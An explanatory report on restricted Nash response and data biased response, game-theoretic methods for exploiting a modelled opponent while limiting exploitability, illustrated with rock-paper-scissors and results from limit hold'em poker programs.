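# Restricted Nash response and data biased response: exploiting a modelled opponent while limiting the risk

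## What does a player gain and risk by leaving equilibrium play?

Restricted Nash response and data biased response are two methods for computing how to play against an opponent whose habits a player only partly knows. Both come from the Computer Poker Research Group at the University of Alberta. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced restricted Nash response, and *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) added data biased response.

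A player who has watched an opponent for a while can build an *opponent model*, a full strategy that represents how the opponent will probably play. A strategy tuned to the model wins more than a cautious one if the model is right but can lose heavily if it is wrong, and the player usually can't tell beforehand whether the model is right. Game theory has exact measures of the possible gain and loss.

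### Equilibrium, best response and two measures

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at every decision a player may face. Rock-paper-scissors has one decision, so a strategy is three probabilities. Here, the winner of a round takes one point from the loser, and a tie changes nothing.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can profit by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result, called the *value of the game*, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least that value in expectation against any opponent. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, so a player need not guess which equilibrium the opponent has in mind (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014, *Computing Approximate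 Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*). In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3, and the value is 0.

If an opponent model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, rock breaks even against it, since it loses to paper as often as it beats scissors. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per round. Scissors averages −0.25. The *best response*, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy, is therefore to play paper every time. The equilibrium strategy averages 0 against every opponent, so it gives up the 0.25 per round that paper would earn. But a player who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

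Write u(σ, τ) for the expected result of strategy σ against opponent strategy τ, and v for the value of the game. Then:

- gain of σ against τ = u(σ, τ) − v
- exploitability of σ = the largest value of v − u(σ, τ) over all opponent strategies τ

"Exploitation" is the Alberta papers' term for the gain. Equilibrium play gains 0 against the model and has an exploitability of 0, while always playing paper gains 0.25 against the model and has an exploitability of 1.

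The best response to a wrong model can lose even to an opponent who doesn't always play scissors. Always playing paper earns the opponent's rate of rock minus their rate of scissors, so it loses whenever the opponent plays scissors more often than rock. Opponents can also adapt. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) discusses fictitious play, a learning rule that counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to the counts. An opponent who knows the rule can keep the same counts, predict the next move and beat it.

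A player who stays at equilibrium gives up the chance to exploit weaker opponents, and can finish low in a tournament as a result. McCracken and Bowling reran the entries of the first international programming competition in rock-paper-scissors, which were 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents and one that chose at random with equal probabilities. Each program played 1,000 rounds against every other, and the tournament was run fifty times. The random player, whose strategy is the equilibrium, averaged a total of −36 points and came 20th of 25. The winner, a program called Iocaine Powder, averaged 4,123. But a program that predicts badly can do much worse than the random player. The last-placed program, Peterbot, averaged −19,674.

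### Limit hold'em, its size and its units

Poker adds hidden cards and a sequence of decisions. Kuhn poker is a toy version with three cards (jack, queen, king), one card per player and at most one bet. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two situations form one *information set*, and a strategy must give each action the same probability in both. The value of Kuhn poker is not zero, because the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a bet per hand when both players use equilibrium strategies. The definitions above therefore measure results relative to the game's value, v. A first player whose expected result is never below −1/18 has an exploitability of 0, even if that player loses on average.

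The Alberta group tested its methods in heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, in which the size of every bet is fixed. Johanson (2007) sets out the rules in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*. Before any cards are dealt, one player must put in half a small bet and the other a whole small bet. These payments are called the blinds. Each player then receives two private cards. The first of four betting rounds takes place before any public cards are dealt, and the others follow the first three public cards (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). A player may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips, or raise by matching them and adding one more bet. Each bet is one small bet in the first two rounds and twice that in the last two, with at most four bets in a round. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand wins the pot.

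Players are judged by the amount they win over many hands, so a player who wins a little from everyone can finish behind one who wins a lot from the weak players. Winnings are measured in millibets per hand (mb/h), where a *millibet* is a thousandth of a small bet. A player who always folds loses half a small bet on one hand and a whole one on the next as the blinds alternate, an average of 750 mb/h. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 mb/h can therefore do worse than folding every hand. Johanson and Bowling reckon that a strong player can hope to win about 50 mb/h. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of around 6,000 millibets, so it can take more than a million hands to establish a difference of 10 mb/h with 95% confidence.

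The 2007 and 2009 papers give the game's size as about 9.17 × 10^17 states. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave an exact count of 3.162 × 10^17 states and 3.194 × 10^14 information sets. Either way, the game was too large to solve exactly at the time. Even after merging hands that differ only in their suits, the usual algorithm would have needed 523 terabytes of memory.

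Researchers therefore worked with an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar situations as one. The Alberta group sorted the possible cards into five classes in each of the four betting rounds, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 card sequences instead of billions, and left the betting unchanged. The abstract game has about 6.45 × 10^9 states. To play real poker with a strategy from this game, a program looks up which class its cards belong to and takes the action the strategy prescribes there. Johanson and Bowling could compute a best response in this abstraction in roughly ten minutes. Gain and exploitability in the abstract game may differ from those in real hold'em, where an opponent can distinguish hands that the abstraction groups together.

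The group computed equilibria with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly plays a game against itself. At each information set, it keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the play so far, and it shifts probability towards actions with a positive total. The average of the strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. CFR came within 3 mb/h of an equilibrium of the abstract game in under ten hours.

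Better hardware and algorithms eventually made the full game tractable. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* a strategy for full limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mb/h, which a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish from zero. They also showed that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mb/h to the dealer, an advantage that cancels out as the players swap seats. This removes most of the doubt about how to play safely, but not about how to win the most from a weak opponent, because an equilibrium strategy profits only from mistakes that happen to lose against it.

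### The ε-safe best response

A simple compromise is to flip a biased coin before each game and play the best response on heads and the equilibrium strategy on tails. Johanson and Bowling use this as a baseline. The gain and the exploitability both change linearly with the probability of heads, so a player who picks the best response one time in ten gets a tenth of its gain and, in rock-paper-scissors, a tenth of its exploitability.

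McCracken and Bowling had already proposed something better. They call a strategy *ε-safe* if its expected result never falls more than ε below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does; in other words, its exploitability is at most ε. From all the ε-safe strategies, the player picks the one that earns the most against the opponent model:

- ε-safe best response to τ = the strategy σ that maximises u(σ, τ), subject to exploitability of σ ≤ ε

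Only equilibrium strategies qualify when ε is 0, while every strategy qualifies when ε is as large as the worst possible loss, so the rule then selects the ordinary best response. By construction, no strategy with the same exploitability gains more against the model than the one the rule selects.

The rock-paper-scissors model shows how much this can matter. For ε = 0.1, the table gives the expected result of four strategies against each pure move, along with the two measures.

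| Strategy (rock / paper / scissors) | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper (0% / 100% / 0%) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coin flip, best response one time in ten (30% / 40% / 30%) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| ε-safe best response, ε = 0.1 (33.3% / 43.3% / 23.3%) | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

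The ε-safe best response earns twice as much as the coin flip for the same risk. The coin flip loses only to scissors and breaks even against paper, so it leaves part of the permitted loss unused. The ε-safe best response plays scissors less often, so it also loses 0.1 against paper but wins more against rock, the most common move in the model.

The limit on losses holds even if the model is wrong, but the gain depends entirely on the model. If the real opponent favours paper, the strategy in the last row loses, but by at most 0.1 per round in expectation. McCracken and Bowling compare this to insurance, because the player gives up a little when the predictions are right to avoid ruin when they are wrong.

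In their experiments, programs gave up little by limiting their risk. They let each of the 24 predicting programs follow its own predictions only as far as the current ε allowed, which rose and fell with the program's results. Fifteen programs scored significantly better and none significantly worse. Peterbot's score rose from −19,674 points to 101, while Iocaine Powder's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. RussRocker4, a middling program, had lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points per match without the limit. With it, RussRocker4 lost by 14 and still took 992 points from Peterbot.

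McCracken and Bowling also tried Hedge, a learning algorithm that in this set-up amounts to choosing at random between the program's prediction and random play, with probabilities based on past results. Hedge helped the weak programs but significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. This comparison is consistent with the table above but is not a clean test of it, because the two methods also use different rules to adjust how cautiously they play.

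The examples so far use rock-paper-scissors because the best ε-safe strategy is easy to compute there. A program can't check every ε-safe strategy, since there are infinitely many, but it can find the best one quickly with linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear inequalities. The opponent has only three moves, and each gives one such inequality, which requires the player to lose no more than ε on average against that move.

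A game with many decisions, written the same way, needs one inequality for each of the opponent's deterministic strategies, which are complete plans of what to do at every information set. The number of such plans grows exponentially. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 of them, according to Bowling and colleagues. A more compact formulation, the sequence form, avoids this growth, but efficient linear programming on it needs memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, which is far too much for an abstraction of hold'em with billions of states. McCracken and Bowling reported that extending their algorithm to games with several states was "non-trivial", and that their proof of long-run safety no longer held once an action could affect later situations as well as the immediate payoff.

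By 2007 CFR could approximate equilibria in games of that size. But CFR takes a game as its input and has no way to impose a limit on a strategy's worst-case loss. Restricted Nash response instead changes what the opponent may do in the game and lets the player choose any strategy, so an ordinary equilibrium solver can compute the solution.

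## How does a restricted Nash response work?

The modified game adds one chance event before each hand, and the player never learns its outcome. Johanson and colleagues motivate this change with the example of a player who has faced a poker program before and now faces a new version. The player guesses that the new version will play 75% of hands exactly as the old one did, but knows nothing about how it will play the other 25%. In the worst case, Johanson points out, the program uses those other hands to counter anyone who tries to exploit the old version's strategy. A restricted Nash response (RNR) is the player's best strategy against such an opponent.

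### The modified game

The construction needs the original game, an opponent model and a number p between 0 and 1.

1. Before the hand starts, a biased coin lands on "model" with probability p and on "free" with probability 1 − p. The opponent sees the result and the player doesn't.
2. On "model", the opponent has to follow the opponent model until the hand ends. On "free", the opponent may use any strategy.
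3. The hand then follows its ordinary rules and ends in the ordinary payoffs.
4. A solver computes an equilibrium of this whole game, coin included. The player's half of that equilibrium is the RNR.

The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0, because the model is not used, and a best response to the model when p = 1, because the opponent always follows it.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original game tree under a single chance node. In one copy, the opponent's decisions become chance events with the model's probabilities. In the other, the opponent chooses freely. (The paper's introduction uses p for the probability of the worst-case opponent, the reverse of its meaning in this report.) The player can't tell the copies apart, so each of the player's information sets spans both. In Kuhn poker,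 for example, the information set of a player holding the queen contains four possibilities instead of two, because the opponent may hold either of the other two cards and may be following the model or choosing freely.

The method depends on hiding the coin from the player. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the model plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. If p is 0.8, a player who saw the coin would play paper on "model" and the equilibrium strategy on "free", earning 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 per round without any risk. A player who can't see it has to find one strategy that does well enough in both cases.

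The free opponent knows that the player is trying to exploit the model and, as Milec and colleagues stress, generally replies with something other than an ordinary equilibrium strategy. Suppose the player replaced the free opponent with the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors and computed a best response to the blend. Every move averages 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so only the model would affect the choice, and the player would play paper every time, even at p = 0.01. The player would then take the full risk of a best response despite having almost no confidence in the model.

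### The formal definition

Over many hands, the opponent in the modified game mixes the model and the free strategy. This mixture can be written as a single strategy, but averaging the two sets of probabilities at each information set gives the wrong answer. Suppose p is 0.5, and the model always raises at its first decision and folds if the player raises back. The free strategy raises in one hand out of ten and then always calls. In 200 hands, the opponent raises in all of the roughly 100 hands where it follows the model, and in about 10 of the roughly 100 where it plays freely. About 100 of the 110 raises therefore come from the model, so if the player raises back, the opponent folds with probability 10/11, whereas a plain average would give 1/2.

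The general formula weights each strategy by how often it leads to the information set in question. Write m for the model, τ for the free strategy, and π(I) for the probability that a strategy chooses all the earlier actions needed to reach information set I. The probability of action a at I is then:

mix_p(m, τ)(I, a) = [p·π_m(I)·m(I, a) + (1 − p)·π_τ(I)·τ(I, a)] / [p·π_m(I) + (1 − p)·π_τ(I)]

If the opponent takes an action that the model never takes with any cards, the model's weight drops to 0. From there on the player knows that the opponent is free, and plays the rest of the hand accordingly. The formula assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own earlier actions. With perfect recall, the probabilities of all outcomes combine in proportion to p, and so do the expected results:

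u(σ, mix_p(m, τ)) = p·u(σ, m) + (1 − p)·u(σ, τ)

Johanson and colleagues define a *restricted Nash equilibrium* as a pair in which each side does its best against the other, given that the opponent can only choose the free part. In the notation used here, it consists of a player's strategy σ* and a free strategy τ* such that:

- σ* maximises u(σ, mix_p(m, τ*)) over all of the player's strategies σ
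- τ* minimises u(σ*, mix_p(m, τ)) over all of the opponent's strategies τ

The strategy σ* is then a *p-restricted Nash response* to m.

The free opponent has no influence on the hands that follow the model. So τ* is simply the strategy that hurts σ* most, and it holds the player to v minus the exploitability of σ*. Since equilibrium strategies are the ones with the best worst case, an RNR is any strategy that maximises

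p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

Dividing this form by p shows that each unit of exploitability counts as much as (1 − p)/p units of gain. This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, 1/4 at p = 0.8, and 1/19 at p = 0.95. The player accepts more exploitability only where the extra gain is at least (1 − p)/p times the added exploitability.

### Rock-paper-scissors solved

For the rock-heavy model, the RNR changes only twice as p rises from 0 to 1.

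| Confidence p | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The first threshold is at p = 2/3 because the model plays rock half the time, which makes rock at least p/2 of all rounds. While p is below 2/3, p/2 is less than a third, and the free opponent can play enough paper and scissors to bring all three moves to exactly one third overall. The player can't win anything on average from such an opponent, and if the player leaned towards paper, the free opponent would play more scissors. Once p passes 2/3, rock makes up more than a third of all rounds whatever the free opponent does.

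One can check the answer at p = 0.8 by hand. The player plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3. A free opponent who plays paper wins a third of the rounds and ties the rest, for an average of 1/3. One who plays scissors wins two thirds and loses one third, which also averages 1/3. Rock loses two thirds of the time. The free opponent therefore does equally well with any mixture of paper and scissors, and in equilibrium plays paper 1/3 of the time and scissors 2/3.

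Adding the rounds that follow the model, the opponent plays rock 6/15 of the time, paper 4/15 and scissors 5/15. The player's results against this are:

- rock: 5/15 − 4/15 = 1/15
- paper: 6/15 − 5/15 = 1/15
- scissors: 4/15 − 6/15 = −2/15

Rock and paper earn the player the same amount and scissors earns less, so the player also has no reason to change strategy. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, in which the player earns 1/15 per round. If the player always played paper, the free opponent would answer with scissors, and the player would earn 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, which is no better than the ordinary equilibrium strategy.

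Comparing the added gain with the added exploitability gives the same thresholds. Switching from the equilibrium strategy to the one in the middle row adds 1/6 to the gain and 1/3 to the exploitability, a ratio of 1/2. Switching from there to always playing paper adds only 1/12 to the gain and another 2/3 to the exploitability, a ratio of 1/8. A switch is worthwhile when its ratio exceeds the weight on exploitability, (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.8 the weight is 1/4, so the player makes the first switch but not the second. The thresholds are p = 2/3, where the weight equals 1/2, and p = 8/9, where it equals 1/8.

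A player who puts 60% weight on the model can still gain nothing from it, because the remaining 40% stands for an opponent who knows the player's strategy and plays the most damaging reply. That is much worse than facing an opponent the player knows little about, so p isn't quite the ordinary probability that the model is right.

### The coin belongs to the imagined opponent

An RNR and the earlier baseline both use a coin flip with probability p. The baseline flips the coin to choose the player's own strategy, whereas the RNR's coin flip is part of an assumption about how the opponent plays. The solver uses that assumption to find one strategy, which the player follows in the real game.

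With p = 0.8 in each role, a player who flips the coin to choose their own strategy gains 0.2 against the model and has an exploitability of 0.8. The RNR gains slightly less, about 0.17, but its exploitability is 0.33.

A fairer comparison gives both strategies the same exploitability. To reach 1/3, the coin-flipping player must use the best response in only one round out of three. The gain is then 1/12, half of what the RNR earns. The combined strategy is rock 2/9, paper 5/9 and scissors 2/9, so it still plays scissors in two rounds out of nine, although scissors is the worst move against the model. The RNR never plays scissors and keeps rock at one third. Rock breaks even against the model and beats scissors, the opponent's best answer to paper, so it offers protection while giving up less against the model than scissors would. The coin-flipping player cannot produce this strategy, because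 the best response contains neither rock nor scissors and the equilibrium strategy contains equal amounts of both, so any mix of the two has as much scissors as rock.

Johanson drew the same comparison for hold'em, using a model of PsOpti4, an early poker program that plays close to equilibrium. The coin flips form a straight line from the equilibrium strategy to the best response, and the RNRs lie above that line everywhere between the two ends. The line may slightly overstate the coin flips' exploitability, though, because it takes a weighted average of the exploitability of the two strategies. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) also uses this average. It is exact in rock-paper-scissors, but in general it is only an upper limit, because the opponent strategy that best punishes the best response may make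 mistakes that lose to the equilibrium strategy, and the coin-flipping player recovers something from those. Even so, the coin flip can't win more against the model than an RNR with the same exploitability, as the proof below shows.

A recent experiment shows how much the two uses of p can differ in a card game. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built a program for Leduc hold'em that estimates an opponent model during play and computes a restricted response to it. Its strategies had an exploitability of 0.15. Mixing a best response with an equilibrium strategy, using the same estimates and the same p, gave an exploitability of 2.04. Unlike the original RNR, their solver applies the model separately at each information set, and their program also rejects any strategy that exceeds its risk limit. The comparison holds p equal rather than the gain, so it doesn't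 measure how much more efficient the restricted response is. It does show that using a value of p chosen for one method in the other could be a serious mistake.

### Why no equally safe strategy gains more

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the RNR is the best strategy available at its level of risk. Johanson and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this is always true. If σ is a p-restricted Nash response to the model m, with p above 0, and ε is the exploitability of σ, then σ is an ε-safe best response to m.

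When p = 1, σ is a best response to the model, so no strategy gains more against it. When p < 1, let τ be the free opponent's strategy in the equilibrium.

1. The free opponent affects the player only in free hands, and so uses the strategy that hurts σ most. By the definition of exploitability, u(σ, τ) = v − ε.
2. The player's expected result in the modified game is therefore p·u(σ, m) + (1 − p)·(v − ε).
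3. Take any other strategy σ′ whose exploitability is at most ε. It earns at least v − ε against every opponent, including τ. Against the same mixture of m and τ, its result is at least p·u(σ′, m) + (1 − p)·(v − ε).
4. Since σ is a best response to that mixture, its result in step 2 is no smaller than the result of σ′. The terms with (1 − p) cancel, and dividing by p leaves u(σ, m) ≥ u(σ′, m).

So no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. This includes the coin flip between two strategies, which is itself a strategy with its own exploitability.

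The division in the last step is impossible at p = 0, and the theorem itself fails there. A game can have many equilibrium strategies that are equally safe but win different amounts from a weak opponent. Kuhn poker has a continuum of them for the first player, as Ponsen and colleagues describe, and a solver may return any of them at p = 0. With a small enough positive p, the solver returns an equilibrium strategy that wins the most against the model.

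As with any ε-safe strategy, only the limit on losses still holds if the model is wrong. The response that plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 loses an average of 1/12 per round against an opponent who plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, well within its limit of 1/3.

Theorem 1 also doesn't account for partial knowledge about how the model might be wrong. The free opponent may use any strategy, including some that no real opponent would play, so the RNR suits a player who has one model and doesn't trust any account of its errors. A player who could list the likely alternatives to the model, with a probability for each, might do better on average by planning for those instead.

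The proof requires a two-player zero-sum game from its first step, which relies on the free opponent's best reply also being the worst outcome for the player. If both sides can gain or lose together, an opponent who follows their own interests may choose a less damaging reply, and a limit based on that reply wouldn't protect the player from a hostile opponent. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý suggest assuming that the free opponent wants to minimise the player's result, whatever the real opponent's preferences are. Only the player's payoffs then matter, so the game becomes zero-sum. The drawback is that the player also guards against opponents who would harm themselves just to do damage. With three or more players the problem is harder, because equilibrium strategies no longer guarantee a fixed value from which ε could be measured.

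### The trade-off curve and its gaps

The largest possible gain against the model, plotted for each level of exploitability, forms a concave curve, which can flatten as exploitability increases but never gets steeper. Choosing between any two strategies on the curve with a weighted coin flip yields the weighted average of their gains and at most the weighted average of their exploitabilities. The best strategy at the same level of exploitability does at least as well as this mixture, so the curve can't dip below the straight line between any two of its points.

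An RNR is more useful the more sharply the curve of gain against exploitability bends. If the curve were straight, choosing at random between the equilibrium and the best response would do just as well. In rock-paper-scissors, the player gets two thirds of the best response's gain with one third of its exploitability. Li and Huang found a much sharper bend in Leduc hold'em against an opponent with many mistakes spread over the game, where p = 0.5 gave 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Johanson and colleagues found that the curves in hold'em were "highly concave" too. Against the PsOpti4 model, even lowering p from 1 to 0.99 removed a large part of the exploitability and only a small part of the gain.

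Raising p puts less weight on exploitability, so with exact solutions both the gain and the exploitability rise or stay the same. A player who wants to keep exploitability below some ε can therefore try different values of p and measure the exploitability of each resulting strategy. Li and Huang's solver applies the model differently and stops after a fixed number of steps, so they don't rely on this relationship. Their program checks each candidate strategy separately before using it.

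Johanson and colleagues conclude that varying p can produce the best strategy for any chosen ε. This needs a qualification, because in the small example the ε-safe best response for ε = 0.1, described earlier, is not in the table of RNRs above. On the first stretch of the curve, every unit of risk brings exactly half a unit of gain, so a player with p below 2/3 takes no risk, and one with p just above 2/3 takes all the risk on that stretch. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore makes the exploitability jump from 0 to 1/3.

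At exactly p = 2/3, the strategy for ε = 0.1 is an RNR, but so is every other strategy on the same straight piece of the curve, and a solver may return any of them. Larger games have such ties too, because the curve of any finite game consists of straight pieces. A sweep over p finds the corners, and can return the points between them only at the values of p where strategies tie.

There are two ways to fill the gaps. One is to randomise between neighbouring corners. For example, playing the response for p = 0.7 in three rounds out of ten and the equilibrium strategy in the other seven gives the strategy for ε = 0.1. This mixture is still optimal because the curve is a straight line between the two corners. The other way is to fix ε and solve for the strategy directly, as McCracken and Bowling did for rock-paper-scissors. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario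 control* (2024) gives a linear program of this kind for any two-player game that fits in a payoff matrix, with the permitted worst case as an input, an approach that suits games with few strategies.

The gaps seem to matter less in hold'em. For each of seven opponent programs, Johanson and colleagues found a p that brought the exploitability close to their target of 100 mb/h, presumably because a game with billions of states has so many corners that one usually lies near the target.

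### Solving the modified game

Since the modified game is an ordinary zero-sum game, any method for computing equilibria will do. Johanson and colleagues describe two.

The first is linear programming in the sequence form, which describes a strategy by its *realization plan*. For each sequence of a player's own actions, the plan gives the probability that the player chooses all of them. The realization plan of a mixture of two strategies is the weighted average of their plans, so an opponent who follows the model with probability p must choose each sequence with at least p times the model's probability. Conversely, if a realization plan meets all these lower bounds, subtracting p times the model's plan and dividing by 1 − p gives a valid free strategy. The programmer therefore adds one lower bound for each of the opponent's sequences to the usual linear program for an equilibrium.

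In rock-paper-scissors at p = 0.8, the opponent must play rock at least 40% of the time and paper and scissors at least 20% each, and can split the remaining 20% freely. In the equilibrium worked out above, the opponent puts all of that 20% on paper and scissors.

For hold'em the linear program needs too much memory, so the Alberta group used CFR. Johanson explains that ordinary CFR has two learning agents that play against each other, and that the RNR version adds a fixed agent that follows the model. The fixed agent shares the opponent's seat with a learning agent that tries to beat the player. In each iteration the player updates its running totals against both, with weight p on the fixed agent and 1 − p on the learning one. The player's average strategy approaches an RNR.

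Computing an RNR takes about three times as long as computing an equilibrium. By Johanson's count, the program makes six passes through the game tree per iteration instead of four, so each run takes about 1.5 times as long. A complete RNR needs two runs because the two seats in poker have different strategies and the method restricts only one seat at a time. On a 2.4 GHz processor, the group could produce an RNR in the five-class abstraction in under a day, and Johanson estimated that competitive versions with ten or twelve classes would take less than a month.

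Milec, Kubíček and Lisý point out that the player uses the same strategy in both copies of the game, so the solver can work on a single tree instead of storing two. It computes once how likely the modelled opponent is to choose the actions leading to each final outcome, and combines these probabilities with the free opponent's in every iteration.

CFR only approximates a solution, which weakens Theorem 1 slightly. If the player's worst-case result in the modified game is within a small amount δ of the best possible, the gain against the model is within δ/p of the most that any equally safe strategy could achieve. The same error therefore matters more when p is small. The limit on losses must be calculated separately, because neither p nor the solver directly gives the exploitability of the finished strategy. The group found it by computing a best response to each RNR. In hold'em, that calculation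 and the theorem both apply only to the abstract game.

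## How do best responses and restricted responses fare against poker programs?

By Theorem 1, an RNR does at least as well against the model as any strategy that risks no more, but only within the abstract game. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues tested how such responses do in real hold'em, both against the program behind the model and against other programs. They computed a best response and an RNR for each of seven poker programs, and played all fourteen strategies against the seven programs and an equilibrium program.

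All eight opponents came from the Alberta group:

- PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 are early programs that play near equilibrium, PsOpti6 being the weaker. Together they formed Hyperborean, which won the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, an annual contest between programs.
- S1239, S1399 and S2298 also play near equilibrium, and come from a newer algorithm with a larger abstraction. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how many iterations the algorithm ran.
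- A60 and A80 are failed attempts at strategies for beating particular opponents. The right opponent wins more than 1,000 mb/h from either, so both can do worse than folding every hand.
- CFR5 is an approximate equilibrium strategy that the group computed with CFR, in the same five-class abstraction as the responses.

The programs played duplicate matches to reduce the effect of luck. In a duplicate match, two programs play a series of hands, then clear their memories, swap seats and replay the same cards, so each program plays both sides of every deal. According to Johanson, this lowers the standard deviation of a hand's result from about 6,000 millibets to about 1,600. Each pair of programs played ten duplicate matches. Matches involving PsOpti4 or PsOpti6 had 10,000 hands each, and the results are accurate to about 20 millibets per hand (mb/h). The other matches had 500,000 hands each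 and are accurate to about 2 mb/h.

### Building a model by counting

An ordinary best-response calculation needs the opponent's complete strategy and the abstraction it uses. The group had neither for programs written elsewhere, so it developed *frequentist best response* (FBR), which needs only a record of the opponent's play:

1. The target program plays a large number of hands of full hold'em, and the researchers record all the cards, including those of a player who folds.
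2. For every decision the target made, a computer finds the matching information set in the abstract game and adds one to the count for the action chosen.
3. At each information set, the model plays each action as often as the target did there. If the target never reached the information set, the model calls.
4. The computer calculates a best response to this model in the abstract game.

If the target reached an information set 40 times and folded 4 times, called 26 times and raised 10 times, the model folds there 10% of the time, calls 65% and raises 25%. The method doesn't account for how many observations these percentages are based on. If the target reached an information set only once and raised, the model always raises there.

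How well a response works depends heavily on which opponent the target played in the recorded hands. Johanson and colleagues got the best results with Probe, a trivial player that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. Johanson found that even a large amount of data from PsOpti4 playing itself didn't yield a useful response to it. One reason is that a fold ends the hand, so no later decisions can be observed. Another is that a program playing itself never gets into situations that its own style avoids. For example, PsOpti4's designers allowed for at most three bets in a round, although the rules permit four, so PsOpti4 never faces a fourth bet against itself. Self-play therefore can't reveal that PsOpti4 leaves another player's fourth bet out of its count of the pot and misjudges its later decisions.

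The number of hands required depends on how badly the target plays. A response based on 10,000 hands beat A80, but one for S2298 needed 600,000 hands to break even, presumably because errors in the model easily outweigh the small mistakes of a near-equilibrium program. Johanson and colleagues say they usually use 5 million hands and that 1 million is enough for a reasonable response. In his thesis, which includes the same results, Johanson gives 1 million for the five-class abstraction and reports little improvement beyond that.

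Johanson also compared ways of filling the gaps in the model. Assuming that the opponent always calls worked better than assuming that it always raises or using either of two mixtures of calling and raising, though the choice mattered less with more data. A finer abstraction also helped if there was enough data. With eight classes per betting round instead of five, the response to PsOpti4 won 167 mb/h instead of 137.

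These are unusually good conditions for modelling an opponent. The researchers could make the target play millions of hands against a player of their choice and see every card. Nobody can do that with a human, or with a rival's program during a tournament. In 2009, Johanson and Bowling turned to models built from limited data.

### Best responses against the wrong opponent

Every FBR strategy beat the program it was meant for, by margins from 33 mb/h against S2298 to 2,170 mb/h against A60. CFR5 also beat all seven programs, but by only 17 to 123 mb/h. It won 93 mb/h from A60, less than a twentieth of what the best response won.

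Against opponents other than their targets, the FBR strategies lost 42 of 49 pairings. The response to A60 lost 701 mb/h to A80, almost as much as folding every hand. A60 is a very weak program, yet all six FBR strategies computed for other targets lost to it, by 48 to 557 mb/h. Averaged over all eight opponents, including each strategy's own target, the seven strategies scored between −148 and 3 mb/h, compared with 56 for CFR5. The response to A60 averaged −142 mb/h even though it won 2,170 mb/h against A60.

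A best response can lose this much because, at each information set, it takes the action that earns the most against the model, even if the advantage is small and the loss would be large if the opponent acted differently. Gaps in the model add to the losses. Where the target was never observed, the model always calls, so the best response never bluffs there, and a real opponent can safely fold to its bets.

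All seven off-target wins came from the responses to S1239, S1399 and S2298. The response to S1399 won 75 mb/h from S1239, a program made with the same algorithm and abstraction. The response computed for S1239 won 106 mb/h, so using the response to even a closely related program reduced the winnings by about 30%.

### Restricted responses in the same matches

For the RNRs, Johanson and colleagues used the same counting method to model the seven programs, and chose p separately for each so that the response's exploitability in the abstract game was close to, but not above, 100 mb/h. The table gives average winnings in full hold'em, in mb/h. The last three columns average each response's results against the seven opponents other than its target. These averages were calculated from the published results and don't appear in the paper.

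| Target | FBR against target | RNR against target | CFR5 against target | FBR against the others | RNR against the others | CFR5 against the same others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −63 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −11 | 52 | 54 |
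| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −30 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −2 | 57 | 62 |

Each RNR won more from its target than CFR5 did. Against S1239, S1399 and S2298, the RNRs kept nearly all of the best response's gain. Against A60 and A80, they kept little more than a quarter, because the limit of 100 mb/h stopped them from exploiting most of those programs' mistakes.

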